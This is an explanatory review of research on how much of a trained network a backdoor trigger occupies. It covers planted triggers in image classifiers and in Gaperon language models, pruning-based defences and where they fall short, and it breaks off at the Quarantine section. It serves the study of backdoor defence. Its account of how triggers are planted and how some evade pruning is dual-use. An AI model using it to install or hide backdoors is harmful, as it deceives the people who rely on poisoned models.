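# How many neurons or weights a backdoor trigger occupies in a trained network

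## What it means to measure the size of a trigger's circuit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts them through repeated small corrections on examples. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has trained into the network to appear only when the input contains a particular feature. This feature is the trigger, and the behaviour is the payload. On other inputs, the network works normally. Some of the weights must detect the trigger and switch on the payload. Researchers call the part of a network that produces a given behaviour a circuit, so measuring the size of a trigger's circuit means measuring how much of the network is involved in detecting the trigger and producing the payload.

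The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a small classifier for MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues added copies of the training pictures with one or more bright pixels in the bottom right corner, and in one version of the attack they labelled each marked copy with the next digit up. The network misread 0.48% of ordinary test digits, against 0.50% for a network trained without the marked pictures, so a buyer who tested it only on ordinary digits would not notice the backdoor. It gave the attacker's label on all but 0.56% of the marked digits. The paper notes that one could in principle build this behaviour from three networks: an ordinary classifier, a second one with shifted labels, and a detector that chooses between them. Training produced the equivalent within the original architecture, without adding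 any neurons.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a family of language models, which continue a text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and planted two harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 training samples, each used once and scattered among trillions of tokens. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion weights, 98.9% at 8 billion and 99.3% at 24 billion.

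Those last figures are attack success rates, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, 99.52% for the digit classifier. The false-trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears anyway. Gu and colleagues guarded against false triggers by putting the trigger in a corner that is dark in every unmarked picture. Anyone who cuts a network down to find its trigger circuit has to check this rate as well as the attack success rate, because a damaged language model that answers everything in French has a perfect attack success rate even though its output no longer depends on the trigger.

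The size of a trigger's circuit matters first of all for removing backdoors. If a few neurons serve the trigger and do nothing measurable on clean inputs (a dedicated circuit), deleting them should do almost no harm. Deletion may also be necessary, because retraining on clean examples tends not to change neurons that those examples never activate, as *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) points out. If the trigger works through parts that ordinary inputs also need (a shared circuit), as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found for the Gaperon triggers, deleting those parts risks damaging the network's other behavior. Size is also of theoretical interest because it might indicate how much extra complexity a network needs to behave differently under a condition, though it is disputed whether a count of neurons or weights measures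 that complexity.

### What gets counted, and how to take it away

Each neuron in a network layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. Image classifiers usually use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron whose average activation on clean inputs is at or near zero is called dormant, and dormant neurons are a natural place to start looking for a backdoor.

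Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides over the picture. All the neurons that share one filter form a channel. The first layer of the MNIST network has 16 filters of 5 by 5 weights, and each produces a channel of 24 by 24 neurons. The size of this layer can therefore be given as 16 channels, 9,216 neurons or 400 weights (leaving out biases). Liu and colleagues say in a footnote that by "pruning a neuron" they mean removing one output channel, so their counts of pruned neurons are counts of channels.

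*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model, which is a transformer. At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and each of its 32 layers adds to that list twice. In each layer, 32 attention heads first bring in information from earlier positions, and then an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons, works on each position separately. One can count heads (1,024 in the whole model), neurons, weights, entire layers, or directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of the 4,096 numbers. "Unit" will mean whichever of these is being counted.

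Pruning deletes units permanently, usually in order of a score such as average activation. Ablation replaces a unit's output during a test with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for most units. The choice hardly matters for a neuron that is dormant on clean inputs, because all the options are about the same number. It matters a lot for a shared unit, whose output may be far from zero on every input it normally sees.

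Activation patching is more selective. One runs the network on a triggered input and stores the activations. Then one runs it on a matched input without a working trigger, and finally repeats that untriggered run with a single unit's activation overwritten by the stored value. If the payload comes back, the unit carried it. (Papers on patching often call the triggered run "clean", since it is the run with the behaviour of interest. "Clean" here always means without the trigger.) For the untriggered input Lasnier and colleagues use fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens as the real one, so that the contrast isolates this particular phrase and cancels whatever the model does with Latin in general. Kulumba and colleagues score the result as a percentage:

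recovery = 100 × (D_patched − D_untriggered) / (D_triggered − D_untriggered)

Here D is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English tokens. If, for example, D is 5 with the trigger, −1 without it, and 2 after patching the unit, then patching has recovered 3 of the 6 points, or 50% of the effect.

Patching can also go the other way, by copying a value from the untriggered run into a triggered one to see whether the payload disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this tests whether a unit's activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, whereas copying the triggered value into an untriggered run tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore it.

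### Four quantities under one word

When somebody reports that a trigger "occupies" so many neurons, the number could be any of four things.

The size of a trigger's circuit could mean the figure a defender wants, which is the size of the smallest removal set. This is the fewest units whose ablation stops the trigger from working while preserving clean behaviour.

The size of a trigger's circuit could be the size of the smallest sufficient set, meaning the fewest units that, with all others ablated, still respond to the trigger and do not respond without it. This set may have more than one member even if patching a single unit restores the payload, because the patched activation already reflects the computation upstream of it. A late neuron can restore the payload on its own even if half a dozen earlier units had to act before it could fire. In language models, a sufficient set for the French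 trigger must also include the units needed to write French at all, and most of them have nothing specific to do with the three Latin words.

The size of a trigger's circuit could be the number of units that contribute to the payload when the whole network runs undisturbed. Even this definition is imprecise, because some attention heads contribute to a task only when another head fails, taking over part of its function. It is not obvious whether to count these backups.

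Finally, the size could be the circuit's description length, the number of bits in its shortest specification under a stated code. Unlike the other three measures, which count parts, description length measures how much information is needed to rebuild the circuit.

A trigger small enough to work out by hand pulls these quantities apart.

### A trigger on four pixels

Take a digit classifier and look at four pixels in a corner, x1 to x4, each equal to 1 if bright and 0 if dark. The trigger is all four bright. Add to the network a neuron that computes

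h = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 3)

With four bright pixels, the sum is 4 and h is 1. With three, the sum is 3 and h is 0. With fewer, the expression inside ReLU is negative, so h is also 0. The neuron therefore fires only on the trigger. Its output is multiplied by an output weight and added to the score of the attacker's target class. Suppose that adding 8 to this score is enough to lift the class above all others on any picture, and that adding less never is. The part of the network that reads digits stays in place, and only the added neurons count toward the circuit's size.

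Consider three networks. Network (a) has one such neuron with output weight 10, network (b) has two copies, each with output weight 10, and network (c) has ten copies, each with output weight 1. All three assign the same labels. Each has an attack success rate of 100%, a false-trigger rate of zero, and unchanged clean accuracy.

| | (a) one neuron, weight 10 | (b) two copies, weight 10 each | (c) ten copies, weight 1 each |
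|---|---|---|---|
| Push on a triggered picture | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Smallest sufficient set | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Smallest removal set | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neurons taking part | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Attack success rate after ablating any one neuron | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In (b), either copy alone supplies a push of 10, so one is enough, but both must be removed to stop the trigger. In (c), it takes eight copies to reach 8. Ablating two leaves a push of exactly 8, so the trigger still works, but ablating a third leaves 7 and stops it. In general, if there are n identical copies and at least k are needed, the smallest sufficient set has k members and the smallest removal set has n − k + 1. These sizes add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of copies, a circuit that looks larger by the sufficient count looks smaller by the removal count.

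This is a simple case of a more general relation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the smallest set of units that blocks a behaviour is the smallest set that shares at least one member with every sufficient set, and that the smallest sufficient set is likewise the smallest that shares at least one member with every blocking set. In (c), removing two neurons fails to block the behaviour because the other eight form a sufficient set, whereas removing any three leaves only seven. The theorem assumes that a sufficient set stays sufficient when units are added to it. That holds for these ten copies, but a real network may contain units that counteract the payload. A defender's removal set must also preserve clean accuracy, which the theorem does not require.

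The bottom row of the table shows that searching for a circuit one unit at a time can miss it entirely. In (b) and (c), ablating any single neuron leaves the attack success rate at 100%, so the search would find no circuit. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this problem to a puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without any one of the rocks, so a test that counts something as a cause only if the effect disappears without it misses both.

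Ablating one neuron can miss these circuits partly because the measure is pass-or-fail. Recording the target class's score instead of the final label makes the effect visible, since ablating one neuron lowers the push from 20 to 10 in (b) and from 10 to 9 in (c). Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory work because, when many units contribute, few of them will move the output across a threshold alone. This helps as long as contributions add up. If a later unit in (b) caps the push at 10, removing one copy no longer changes the score. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where effects are more often additive, although backup heads were already known.

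Patching in the other direction means copying one neuron's triggered activation into a run on an untriggered picture. In (b) this gives a push of 10 and the payload appears, but in (c) the push is only 1 and the label doesn't change. On a pass-or-fail measure, neither direction of patching finds any of the ten neurons in (c), so one has to intervene on groups of neurons.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a circuit into AND gates, where every input is necessary, OR gates, where any one input is enough, and ADDER gates, where the inputs sum. The smallest set that reproduces the full network's output needs every branch of each AND gate but only one branch of each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal does the most damage needs one branch of each AND gate and every branch of each OR gate. Network (b) is an OR gate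 and follows this rule. Network (c) is an ADDER gate, and Chen and colleagues would put all ten copies into both sets, because they require the first set to match the original output as closely as possible and the removal of the second to change it as much as possible. The sizes 8 and 3 come from testing only whether the target class wins.

The measured size also depends on how low the attack success rate across the test set must fall before the trigger counts as stopped. Suppose half of the pictures in the example need a push of 8 and the other half need only 5. Deleting three of the ten neurons in (c) leaves a push of 7, which still flips the second half, so the attack success rate falls to 50%. Reducing it to zero takes six deletions. The smallest removal set therefore has three members if a 50% rate is acceptable and six if the rate must be zero, so a reported size means little without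 the rate used.

The choice of unit can change the answer even more. The circuit in (a) contains six individual numbers, which are four input weights, a bias of −3 and an output weight. Deleting any one input weight stops the neuron from ever firing, since the three remaining pixels sum to at most 3. The smallest removal set is therefore a single weight, while the smallest sufficient set contains all six numbers. The sufficient set includes the bias because without it a single bright pixel would also activate the backdoor. The trigger would still work, so the attack success rate would not reveal the problem.

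In (c), eight intact copies contain 48 numbers, but ten are enough if we keep two copies and delete both biases. Each copy then outputs the number of bright pixels, so the trigger produces a push of 4 + 4 = 8, while three bright pixels produce only 6. This smaller network passes both parts of the test for a sufficient set, but it works differently from the original. Each original neuron detects the complete pattern, whereas these two only count bright pixels, and the final comparison between classes makes the decision. So a search over weights can return a very small, sufficient circuit that is wrong as an explanation of how the full network recognises its trigger.

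Description length orders the three networks differently again. Describing (a) requires the formula for h and the output weight, while describing (c) requires the same formula, a different output weight, and the words "ten copies of this neuron". Network (c) therefore has ten times as many neurons as (a) and a smallest sufficient set eight times as large, but its description is only a few words longer.

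## Pruning neurons until the trigger stops working

The first evidence that a trigger can have its own neurons came from looking at activations, before any were pruned. When Gu and colleagues displayed the first-layer filters of their backdoored digit classifiers, a few appeared to recognise only the bright pixels in the corner. They then backdoored a larger network that finds and classifies US traffic signs in photographs, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. This time, no first-layer filter stood out. Gu and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the signs, and therefore the triggers, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network needs several layers to detect the trigger.

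Gu and colleagues compared the average activations of the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, on clean pictures and on pictures with the trigger sticker. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present. The sticker did not change the other neurons' activations.

A neuron can respond to a trigger without contributing to the payload. Gu and colleagues also have some evidence that the three groups of neurons do contribute. It comes from an experiment testing whether the backdoor would survive if a user kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network on Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in a weak form, with 61.6% accuracy on triggered signs against 74.9% on clean ones. When they multiplied the three groups' input weights by 20 before the retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%. With a factor of 100, it fell to 30.8%.

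Clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3% and 59.4%, but this doesn't prove that the neurons had helped classify clean inputs. Increasing a neuron's input weights without changing its bias makes it less selective. If we doubled the input weights of the four-pixel detector described earlier, it would fire when only two pixels were bright, because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

### Deleting the quietest neurons first

Liu and colleagues turned the observation about dormant neurons into a way of removing backdoors. Their defender has the network and some clean inputs, but has never seen the trigger. The procedure is short:

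1. Run the clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Continue with the next lowest, and stop once clean accuracy has dropped by more than a fixed amount, which was 4% in these experiments.

They prune only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so deleting a neuron there affects the network's behaviour more. As before, a "neuron" here is a whole channel.

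Liu and colleagues tested this on three networks, each with a backdoor copied from earlier work. The face recogniser learned from photographs of 1,283 people, and they added sunglasses, the trigger, to the pictures of 180 of them. The speech recogniser learned spoken digits from 3,000 clean recordings and 300 triggered ones. For the traffic-sign network, they added a triggered copy of every training picture and gave each copy a randomly chosen wrong label.

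| | Faces | Speech | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | DeepID | AlexNet | Faster R-CNN |
| Trigger | A particular pair of sunglasses | A noise pattern | A Post-it note |
| Payload | One chosen person's identity | The next digit up | Any wrong class |
| Clean accuracy before pruning | 97.8% | 99% | 85% |
| Attack success rate before pruning | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Attack success rate after pruning | 0% | 13% | 35% |

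In all three networks, the attack success rate dropped sharply once pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point. The defender has no triggered inputs to test, so they can't see the drop and have to keep pruning until clean accuracy suffers.

The 35% attack success rate for traffic signs looks worse than it is, because a sticker can make a sign harder to read even for a network without a backdoor. The payload is "any wrong class", so Liu and colleagues define attack success there as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered pictures to accuracy on clean ones. In Gu and colleagues' version of the task, a network without a backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly and 82.0% of signs with a yellow square on them, which gives an attack success rate of about 9% by this formula. The goal in choosing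 a removal set for this kind of payload should therefore be to match the rate of a network without a backdoor, since zero may be out of reach.

### Why 68–82% is not the size of the circuit

These percentages overstate the size of the circuit, because most of each one comes from the order in which channels are deleted. Taken as the circuit's size, they would mean that the trigger occupies about three quarters of the layer, or 174 to 210 channels in a layer of 256.

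Liu and colleagues describe pruning as having roughly three phases. At first it removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, and nothing changes. Then it removes neurons that the trigger activates and clean inputs don't, and the attack success rate falls. Finally it removes neurons that clean inputs use, and clean accuracy falls. Trained networks tend to have many idle neurons whether or not they have a backdoor, so pruning that starts with the least active neurons removes these before it affects the trigger.

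Only the middle phase is informative about the trigger. Removing just the neurons pruned in that phase, and leaving the idle ones in place, should have stopped the trigger equally well, so their number is an upper bound on the fewest neurons in that layer that must be removed to stop it. Liu and colleagues plot the drop and call it sharp, but they don't state how many neurons it spans.

Even a precise plot would be hard to convert into a count. Suppose that 200 channels are completely silent on clean inputs, and that two of them are copies of a trigger detector, either of which is enough to produce the payload. (This is network (b) from the four-pixel example, hidden among 198 idle channels.) All 200 have an average activation of zero, so they tie in the ranking and pruning deletes them in an arbitrary order. The attack success rate stays at 100% until both copies are gone, which happens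 on average at the 134th deletion, and then falls to zero in a single step. Reading the count from the position of the drop would give 134 neurons on average, and reading it from the width would give one, but the smallest removal set has two.

Real networks are less extreme, because the neurons that serve the trigger usually activate slightly on clean inputs, which gives them a definite place in the pruning order. But the score that determines this place is computed only from clean inputs, so it contains no information about the trigger.

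### What fine-tuning adds

A defender could also leave the neurons in place and fine-tune the network by training it a little longer on clean inputs. This often fails because it hardly affects dormant neurons. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the weight moved slightly. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, a slight change to one of its input weights normally leaves the output at zero, and a change to its output weight only rescales that zero. Neither change affects the error, so the gradient is zero and the weights keep the values they had after the attacker's training.

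Fine-pruning combines the two steps. It first deletes the quiet neurons, and then fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues report these attack success rates (the starting values differ by about a point from those they give for pruning alone):

| | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

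Fine-pruning cost at most 0.2 points of clean accuracy, and on traffic signs it raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3%.

The explanation about gradients doesn't fit the face recogniser, since fine-tuning alone removed its trigger completely. One possible reason is that a neuron can have an average activation near zero but still fire on, say, one clean picture in a hundred, and it receives a gradient each time it fires. To predict whether fine-tuning will affect a neuron, we should record how often it fires as well as its average activation.

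Fine-pruning is a better defence than pruning alone, but it is less useful for measuring how many neurons a trigger occupies. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so if the trigger stops working, we can't conclude that the deleted neurons were responsible for it. In the speech recogniser, pruning alone left an attack success rate of 13%, and fine-pruning left 2.0%. The further reduction may have come from changes to the remaining weights. To count the neurons whose removal stops the trigger, we need to test it before any retraining.

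Liu and colleagues also produced networks in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, so backdoors don't have to use dormant neurons, although they often do.

### Learning which neurons to delete

A better ranking would identify the trigger's neurons by something other than their inactivity. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found such a property by perturbing the network. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing a separate δ and ξ for each neuron, within a limit ε, to maximize the network's error on clean pictures. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more errors than ordinary ones. Most of these errors assigned pictures to the attacker's target class, although none of the pictures contained the trigger.

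The four-pixel detector shows how this can happen. With ε = 0.4, its input weights can grow from 1 to 1.4 while its bias shrinks from −3 to −1.8. Two bright pixels now give 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, the same output the full trigger produced before the change. Any clean picture with two bright pixels in that corner then gets the attacker's label.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning uses this sensitivity to decide what to delete. Each neuron gets a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. With L standing for the average classification error (the loss) on clean pictures, w for the weights and b for the biases, the method solves

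minimise over m: α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · [maximum over δ and ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)]

The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean pictures. The second term is the network's loss under the most damaging disturbance, and lowering it turns down neurons through which a disturbance could raise the loss. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and Wu and Wang use 0.2.

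In the four-pixel example, lowering the detector's mask to 0.1 reduces its largest possible input weight to 0.5. The detector then does not fire even with three bright pixels, because 1.5 − 1.8 is negative. Lowering the mask does not raise the first term, because the detector never fires on clean pictures. Lowering the mask of a neuron that helps to classify clean pictures would raise that term.

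All masks start at 1. In each round of training, the method moves δ and ξ one step in the direction that increases the loss, and then moves the masks one step in the direction that decreases the whole expression. After 2,000 rounds it deletes the weights of every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and restores the others to full strength. It never retrains the weights, so its results are usable as measurements. (Many networks renormalise each channel's output, which would cancel the disturbance. In those, Wu and Wang disturb the constants of the normalisation step.)

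The method needs clean pictures that partly resemble the trigger. If the four pixels were dark in every clean picture, multiplying the input weights would have no effect, the bias would stay negative, and the detector's mask would stay at 1. A convolutional filter is harder to hide this way because it slides over the whole picture and can pass over similar patterns elsewhere.

### How many neurons Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes

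Wu and Wang's main experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters but only 4,810 neurons by their definition. Because there is only one mask per neuron, 500 clean pictures are enough to train the masks.

The paper reports the number of deleted neurons for one trigger, the Blend attack, which overlays a fixed pattern of random noise on the entire picture at 20% strength. Before pruning, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 94.82%. With the standard settings, the method deleted 233 neurons, or 4.8% of the total. The attack success rate fell to 0.46%, and clean accuracy fell 1.4 points to 93.44%.

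Across six attacks, the method lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.47 points and brought the attack success rate below 1% in five cases. Clean accuracy fell most for the BadNets patch (here a 3-by-3 checkerboard in the corner), from 93.73% to 90.20%.

The number 233 depends heavily on how hard the method searches for a damaging disturbance. Wu and Wang varied both the limit ε and the number of steps spent on increasing the loss in each round:

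| Limit ε | Steps per round | Neurons deleted | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 93.07% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 92.72% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 1.30% | 94.07% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

With ε = 0.1, deleting more neurons weakens the trigger, as expected. With ε = 0.4 the relation reverses, and deleting 296 neurons leaves the trigger working on almost a third of the pictures, whereas deleting 233 nearly eliminates it. The larger set presumably lacks some neurons that matter to the trigger and contains many that don't. Wu and Wang attribute this to the strong disturbance, which makes so many neurons look suspicious that the method can no longer pick out those related to the backdoor.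 Even a network without a backdoor has some sensitive neurons. So 233 is an upper bound on the number of neurons that must be deleted to reach that attack success rate, and we have no reason to think the bound is tight.

A smaller experiment gives the lowest count and shows how much the count depends on where one prunes. Wu and Wang put a square trigger into an MNIST digit classifier with 48 convolutional channels and 512 fully connected neurons, the same totals as in Gu and colleagues' digit classifier. Before pruning, the attack success rate was 99.99% and clean accuracy was 99.34%.

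| Where the method could prune | Neurons deleted | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers only | 2 of 48 | 0.43% | 99.04% |
| Fully connected layer only | 150 of 512 | 4.42% | 92.48% |
| Everywhere | 8 of 560 | 0.32% | 99.22% |

Both of the deleted convolutional channels were in the second layer. The removal set for the same network and trigger can therefore contain 2, 8 or 150 units, depending on which layers are searched. Wu and Wang suggest that simple patterns mostly involve the early layers. If so, a procedure that searches only the last convolutional layer, like Liu and colleagues', will overestimate the size of a simple trigger's circuit. The signal may have spread over many channels by the time it reaches that layer.

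Wu and Wang stopped the trigger from working by deleting two channels, but this doesn't show that those two channels alone are enough to make it work. They also don't report whether deleting just one of them would have stopped it.

### Other rankings and the counts they give

Someone who knows the trigger can rank neurons by the difference between their average activations on triggered and clean inputs. Gu and colleagues did this for the traffic-sign network, but they report three groups of neurons and don't give the number of channels. A defender without the trigger would first have to reconstruct it, which is harder when the trigger is faint or changes from picture to picture. The ranking is also an imperfect measurement because it picks out every neuron that responds to the trigger, even those whose response doesn't affect the output.

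A direct test of a filter's importance is to delete it and measure the change in loss. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, did this for filters in shallow and deep layers of ResNet-18 networks with six different backdoors. They recorded how much deleting each filter raised the loss on clean images and on triggered images with the attacker's labels. Because loss is continuous, these measurements also capture partial contributions.

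Some filters mattered for only one of the two behaviours, and some for neither. Pruning others raised both losses, so those filters served both the trigger and ordinary classification. Li and colleagues call these hybrid filters and assume that their weights still divide into clean ones and backdoor ones. Testing this assumption requires pruning individual weights.

Li and colleagues' own ranking uses magnitude, the overall size of a filter's weights. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights, so a filter tends to keep them only if they are useful. Li and colleagues found that most backdoor filters have larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to clean accuracy. The extra weight presumably serves the trigger. Their method looks for filters that can be scaled down a lot without raising the clean loss, and favors those with large weights. To expose backdoor filters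 with smaller weights, it first trains a copy of the network to do badly on clean pictures, which shrinks the clean filters faster than the backdoor filters.

This method deletes 30 filters from every network. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, that reduced the attack success rate of the BadNets patch from 100% to 0.47% and that of Blend from 99.99% to 0.87%. Wu and Wang needed 233 deletions for a similar reduction in their Blend network. The comparison is rough because the networks were trained separately and Li and colleagues put the trigger in twice the share of training pictures. Still, an almost eightfold difference for the same kind of trigger in the same architecture probably has more to do with the rankings than with the triggers.

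The 30 is a setting, however. Li and colleagues adjust their threshold for each network until exactly 30 filters go, so the number can't tell us whether one trigger's circuit is larger than another's. Over ten attacks, the average attack success rate after pruning was 4.03%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. (The paper gives the fall as 2.19 points, but its figures for the ten attacks average 92.94% before pruning and 92.23% after.)

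Another score is a channel's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change for a given change in its input. A channel with a large constant can respond strongly to a small patch. One can calculate a bound on it from the weights, without running any pictures. Li and colleagues included this ranking in their comparison but didn't report how many channels it removed, so we can compare only its effect:

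| Attack success rate after pruning | BadNets patch | Blend | DFST | Average of ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 25.31% | 76.44% | 80.76% | 60.23% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.12% | 0.90% | 19.80% | 14.31% |
| Lipschitz constant | 1.34% | 1.67% | 58.82% | 21.41% |
| Magnitude | 0.47% | 0.87% | 20.40% | 4.03% |

In DFST, the attacker controls the training process and manipulates it so that the network can't rely on simple features of the trigger. The three newer rankings give nearly the same result on the BadNets patch and on Blend, and none of them removes DFST. After 30 deletions chosen by magnitude, the DFST trigger still works on a fifth of the pictures. This might mean that its circuit is larger, that more of the circuit consists of hybrid filters that the method is meant to preserve, or that the ranking measures the wrong property.

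### Where pruning stands in recent tests

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, write that fine-tuning has generally been a better defence than pruning, and that pruning's results are inconsistent across attacks. They still see advantages in pruning, including that it holds up better when clean data are scarce.

Their own method is useful for measurement because it tests two complementary networks. One mask deletes the components that seem to serve the backdoor, and the trigger should then fail. An inverse mask keeps those components and deletes the ones that serve clean classification, and the trigger should still work. Passing both tests is much stronger evidence than passing only the first, since almost any deletion that is destructive enough will stop a trigger.

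The method also learns a third group of components, a common backbone that neither mask may touch. Without it, the two masks would have to split the network into two separate working networks, each with some channels in every layer. Dunnett and colleagues therefore let most components belong to the backbone. As a result, the inverse mask keeps for the backdoor only the components that set the trigger apart from clean classification, and these can't work without the backbone. The search also runs on artificial triggers made from clean pictures, so its masks may include components that the attacker's real trigger doesn't use.

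Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, questioned the other half of the definition of a removal set, the requirement that clean behaviour survive. Papers usually report how much clean accuracy a backdoored network loses under a defence. A large loss could mean that the trigger shares its neurons with ordinary behaviour, or only that the same deletions would harm any network. To distinguish the two, Xu and colleagues also applied each defence to a twin, a network trained with the same recipe and random seed but with at most ten triggered pictures, too few to install the backdoor.

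Xu and colleagues trained eleven pairs of CIFAR-10 networks from different random seeds, each pair consisting of a network backdoored with the BadNets patch and a clean twin. Fine-pruning lowered the twins' clean accuracy by 1.05 points, even though they had no backdoor to remove. Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered it by 2.49 points in the twins and about 6.5 in the backdoored networks. The difference of four points isn't a clean measure of the accuracy lost by removing the trigger, because the backdoored networks started about two points below their twins, and Xu and colleagues could not determine how much of the difference came from that. A drop in clean accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the trigger shares neurons with normal classification unless the same pruning has been tested on clean twins, and even then it is ambiguous.

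The choice of threshold matters here too. In the benchmark that Xu and colleagues examined, the software sets the threshold for Adversarial Neuron Pruning by checking the attack success rate on test pictures, which a defender couldn't do. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that never uses the trigger, pruning hurt the twins by 6.44 points instead of 2.49. Using the trigger is legitimate for measuring a circuit, though, and the better threshold gives a more accurate removal set.

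The same tests show that the early success of fine-pruning depended heavily on the kind of trigger. It cut the attack success rate of the BadNets patch to 5% or less in all eleven networks. Xu and colleagues also tried fine-pruning, plain fine-tuning and a related method called NAD on four other triggers, including Blend and an artificial reflection, and only 1 of the 69 runs reached that level. Pruning can also fall short in language models when the trigger isn't a fixed word or phrase. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), a trigger based on sentence structure still flipped about 32% of labels after the most effective kind of pruning, compared with about 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

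The clearest recent failure of the dormant-neuron ranking comes from spiking networks, whose neurons add up their inputs over time and emit a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on recordings from cameras that log each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate event. Their trigger changes only the timing of the events, for example by squeezing them into a short burst, and keeps the number at each pixel the same. During training, they applied it only to recordings already in the target class, so every label remained correct.

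Riaño and colleagues then followed Liu and colleagues' pruning procedure without the fine-tuning. They ranked the neurons in the last spiking layer before the output by their average firing rate on 2,000 clean recordings. Starting with the least active, they deleted neurons in batches of about 1% of the layer and stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. They did this for two architectures on three datasets, with three training runs each. In three of the six combinations, the attack success rate didn't change. In the others it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, but the runs varied widely, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points.

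Their explanation is that, because the triggered training examples were genuine members of the target class, the network had to learn the trigger with neurons it already used for clean recordings, and no separate dormant group formed.

The result fits this explanation, but pruning one layer can't establish it, and correct labels alone don't seem to be enough to defeat pruning. Wu and Wang tested two image backdoors that also left every label correct. For one of them, a faint wave pattern, Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed neurons without retraining any weights and cut the attack success rate from 94.26% to 0.28%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.24 points.

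The spiking triggers might have one too. Neurons that fire regularly on clean inputs come late in a ranking by firing rate, even if the network could lose them without much harm, and the procedure may stop before it reaches them. Riaño and colleagues didn't try another way of ranking neurons to find the trigger's. Their experiment shows that the trigger doesn't depend on the quietest neurons of that layer, but it doesn't show how many neurons the trigger does depend on.

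## Keeping only the weights the trigger needs

Pruning until the trigger fails gives an upper bound on the smallest set of parts whose removal disables it. To look for a set that is enough to keep the trigger working, researchers delete as much of the network as possible and check whether what remains still responds to the trigger. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this with individual weights instead of channels. In one small image classifier, the trigger still worked on 94% of pictures when only one in every 2,000 weights was left.

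### Pruning by magnitude, round after round

The procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), which proposed that a large network contains small subnetworks that can learn the task about as well when trained alone. Chen and colleagues applied it to networks with backdoors:

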